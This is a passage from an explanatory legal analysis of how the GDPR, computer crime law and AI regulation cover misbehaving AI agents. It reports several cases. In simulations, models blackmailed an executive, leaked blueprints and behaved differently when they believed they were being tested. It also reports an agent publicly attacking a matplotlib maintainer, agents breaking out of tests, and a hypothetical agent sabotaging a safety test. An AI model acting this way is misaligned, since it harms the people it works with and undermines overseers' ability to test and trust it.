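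Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers designed the situation to leave the agent few other options, so these figures do not show how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test.

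If this blackmail happened at a European company, the company would be the data controller. The emails would be personal data, and information about someone's sex life is sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR. The company would already have had duties such as data minimization, which might have led it to keep the agent away from executives' private messages. The agent would then have had nothing to threaten anyone with, so compliance could have prevented this particular blackmail.

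The breach rules are less useful. If the agent forwards the emails to the executive's wife, it has disclosed personal data without authorization, and the company may have to report a breach. If it only threatens him, the threat is surely unfair processing, but it may not count as a breach because it tells him nothing he did not already know. The company is also less likely to find out about the threat if he gives in and keeps quiet.

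Removing the emails would leave the agent's incentive for blackmail in place. Instructions not to use people's personal affairs as leverage made blackmail much less common but did not eliminate it. In another of Anthropic's simulations, an agent could leak confidential blueprints to a competitor whose goals matched its own, and models from several developers did so. The GDPR would not cover this leak of a business secret, although the agent was again harming its employer to advance its goals.

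Anthropic's (2026) update on this research describes a later case that happened outside a simulation. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him personally to make him change his mind. An article about a named person is personal data, so a maintainer in Europe could try to have it removed. But an agent can write such an article from someone's public posts, so keeping the agent out of private mailboxes would not have helped the maintainer much.

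### A check against the MIT AI Risk Repository

Anyone could pick eleven risks that make data protection law look narrow, so a list that others compiled for another purpose is a useful check on the pattern. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues first published in 2024, contains well over 1,000 risks from existing studies and frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

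Data protection law is mainly about one of those subdomains, the loss of privacy when AI systems obtain, leak or infer sensitive information. It covers parts of many others:

- **Discrimination and toxicity:** the GDPR gives people rights over important automated decisions, but does little about toxic content that is not about anyone in particular.
- **Privacy and security:** besides privacy, this domain includes attacks on AI systems, which the GDPR covers where personal data is at risk.
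- **Misinformation:** the accuracy principle covers a false claim that a man murdered his sons, but not a false claim about a vaccine.
- **Malicious actors:** surveillance and personalized scams usually involve personal data, while weapons development usually does not.
- **Human-computer interaction:** the law protects what a lonely user tells a chatbot, but does little about how much he depends on it.

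The two remaining domains are mostly outside data protection law. One is socioeconomic and environmental harm, such as job losses and pollution. The other is AI system safety, failures and limitations, which includes AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones or have dangerous capabilities. Most of the alignment failures in the table belong to this second domain. The GDPR provides some transparency there, because it requires explanations of some automated decisions, but it does very little about the goals a system pursues.

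This supports the pattern but doesn't measure it precisely, because counting subdomains would give a leaked address the same weight as a biological attack. The repository also reflects what earlier authors chose to write about. In its first version, about 65% of the risks arose after an AI system was deployed and only about 10% before. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in the kind of test it runs before releasing a model, so earlier authors may have paid too little attention to that stage.

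### What other laws cover

Computer crime law protects a system whether or not it holds personal data, so it could cover the Mythos 5 break-in where data protection law does not. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that a human who knowingly broke in this way would violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that the question is more complicated for an agent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether the statute could apply to a company whose agent acted on its own.

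The main difficulty is intent, because the act generally applies to people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without authorization. Anthropic believed that its tests were sealed off, and OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to HSF Kramer. A prosecutor would struggle to show that either company meant to break into anything. The victims could still sue for negligence, which is easier to prove than intent.

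Cybersecurity law would cover the city's water pumps. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many operators of essential services to report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours, even if no personal data is involved. Like the GDPR's breach rules, it makes the attacked organization responsible for reporting.

The AI Act's systemic-risk duties put more responsibility on the developer and cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. California's SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the 2026 break-ins would probably not have qualified on that ground.

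The biggest remaining gaps concern failures inside a developer's own company. Suppose an agent quietly weakens a safety test, and an engineer notices a week later. No customer has lost money, no outsider's computer is involved and nobody's data has leaked. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models are supposed to assess whether their models tend to do such things, but smaller developers may have no legal duty to do so.
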